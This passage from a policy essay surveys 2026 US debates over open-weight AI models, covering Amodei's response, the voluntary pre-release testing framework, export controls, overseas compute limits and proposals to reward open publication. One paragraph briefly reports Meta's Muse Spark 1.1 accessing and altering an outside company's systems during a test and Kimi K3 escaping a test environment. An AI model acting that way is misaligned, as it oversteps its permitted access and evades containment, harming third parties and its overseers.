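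OpenAI's position was less consistent. It signed a letter defending distillation although it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models against its terms. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a widely shared response to K3, arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics rejected the argument as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Ball has a point about incentives, since a company that expects a free imitation within months has less time to recover its training costs. But slower investment in frontier models would hurt developers and their investors first, and many of their customers would still gain from cheaper models.

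### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. For this danger, he thought it irrelevant whether a model's weights were public, since the worst case might be a secret model made for the Chinese army. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that don't behave as their developers intend. Here he thought open weights could add risk, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals. He proposed instead:

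1. stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and acting against smuggling
2. acting against distillation on an industrial scale
3. requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. He wanted each model tested to determine which side it would help more.

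Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly a country could produce a vaccine, so they would answer only part of the question. Amodei also did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. A failed test would have no effect unless it delayed or prevented publication.

His proposals would suit Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Chinese competitors, and a company of Anthropic's size can afford tests more easily than a newcomer. The Hindustan Times argues that his remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power. The exemption for less capable models partly answers this objection, and Anthropic's models would have to pass the same tests.

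### The August decision on federal testing

On 4 August the White House told AI companies that open-weight models would be excluded from its new voluntary framework for testing models before release, which Executive Order 14409 had called for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The exclusion applies to Chinese models too, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

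CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret on 10 September, so there is little public record of the reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and warned that a system of regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

Outside experts gave the practical explanation that the framework depends on developers volunteering a model before release, which a Chinese company has little reason to do. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

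Hoefer's explanation doesn't account for American developers, who could submit a model before they publish its weights. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they were allowed to do this. It also noted that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most.

Once the weights are public, officials can test a model without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The exclusion delays their testing. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, so a 30-day review that began with the announcement would have ended 19 days after the weights came out, unless Moonshot had agreed to wait.

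In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, accessed an outside company's systems during a test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy considers no reason to exempt it from review. He adds that, according to security researchers, K3 also escaped a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

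Critics often object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling the model. That reply is weak because the developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it. Testing an open model with its safeguards already removed would be better, because it would show what a criminal could do with the model.

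MacCarthy also says the government should ban models that fail, which Amodei did not say. He expects a ban to work against most users because they get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This is plausible for a model as large as K3 but less so for one that runs on a home computer. A ban on publication would also face a challenge on free-speech grounds. MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China to deal with companies and servers abroad.

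Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the August meeting they might later extend the framework to open-weight models.

### Export controls and published weights

The government can use export law to control weights without a new act of Congress. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. The threshold for weights was 10^26 operations in training. The rule excluded all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model.

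Suppose a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, more than any open model at the time. Under the rule, it could have needed a licence to copy the weights to a customer's server in Brazil, but not to post them on a website where anyone in Brazil could download them. The distinction is logical because American export law generally does not restrict published technology, and a rule meant to keep valuable secrets from foreign governments has little to protect once the owner publishes them. But such a rule does little to prevent recipients from misusing the model.

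The rule never had much practical effect on weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Opponents of heavy export controls had argued in Tech Policy Press that such controls could damage American innovation and drive away allies.

The government later applied export law to a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. It is debatable whether answering a foreigner's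 questions through an API exports anything, since the weights do not move. The order was still effective because Anthropic controlled the weights. If a developer had already published its weights, the same order would not have stopped people from running the copies they had downloaded.

Officials had also discussed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. ComplexDiscovery notes that a listing mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. Someone who downloads K3 receives something from Moonshot, so a listing is poorly suited to restricting downloads. Sanctions could forbid transactions with Moonshot more broadly.

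Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right points. One such point is the computing needed to train the next model. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing on advanced American chips to Chinese companies. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian account of Reuters' reporting, puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 750 of them running at their theoretical maximum would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in:

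10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15) ≈ 13 million seconds, or about five months

A developer that stayed below the limit would therefore struggle to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing those suppliers could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, and delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

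Some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chan told VOA he expected the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen soon, but said a move to Chinese chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable later.

### A disclosure duty for users of Chinese models

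By November, American officials had still not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. Some officials considered transparency rules for the companies that use AI models rather than those that develop them. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen model powers its customer service agent.

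The plan is meant to embarrass companies into choosing another supplier without formally restricting their choice. Airbnb's customers would learn where the model came from, but nothing about its training data or test results. A notice based only on country of origin would also treat a model run on a company's own servers the same as one that sends customers' data to China.

In a report released in late November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees went further, recommending that Chinese models be banned from federal systems and contract work and removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also called for stronger American alternatives. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found their account of the security risks vague but their evidence of dependence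 convincing. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, 60% of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per word fragment through an API.

These recommendations would limit where Americans use open-weight models but not whether developers may publish them. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

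### Paying developers to publish

If American businesses use Chinese models because domestic ones are too expensive or too few, the government could give American developers a reason to publish more models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed the most developed plan of this kind in October 2026. The plan starts from the leading laboratories' request for an antitrust safe harbour. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, and the laboratories want assurance that they may work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models.

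The Institute would grant that protection to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. It argues that businesses cannot plan around American open releases because those releases are currently occasional and voluntary.

The plan rewards release but does not compel it, because a company can decline the safe harbour and keep all its weights private. For a company that accepts, the commitment would come close to a duty to publish. This goes well beyond the EU's exemption for open models, which saves some paperwork for developers that have already decided to publish. The plan should also be easier to defend in court than an order to publish, since the company accepts the terms in advance.

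Its weakness is the profit a developer would give up. The imagined company in the earlier example would lose $700 million by publishing its weights, so it would accept only if legal protection were worth more than that. Publishing an older or smaller model would reduce the loss, but the Institute wants releases that can beat Chinese alternatives, are safe to publish and don't threaten the developer's intellectual property. It admits that few models may meet all these conditions.

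Independent evaluations would make the schedule less predictable than the Institute hopes. If a model due for release in June failed its evaluation, the developer would have to withhold it, and businesses that had planned around it would have to wait or choose another model. As Chinese open models improve, American releases must be more capable to compete with them, and more capable models are more likely to fail an evaluation.
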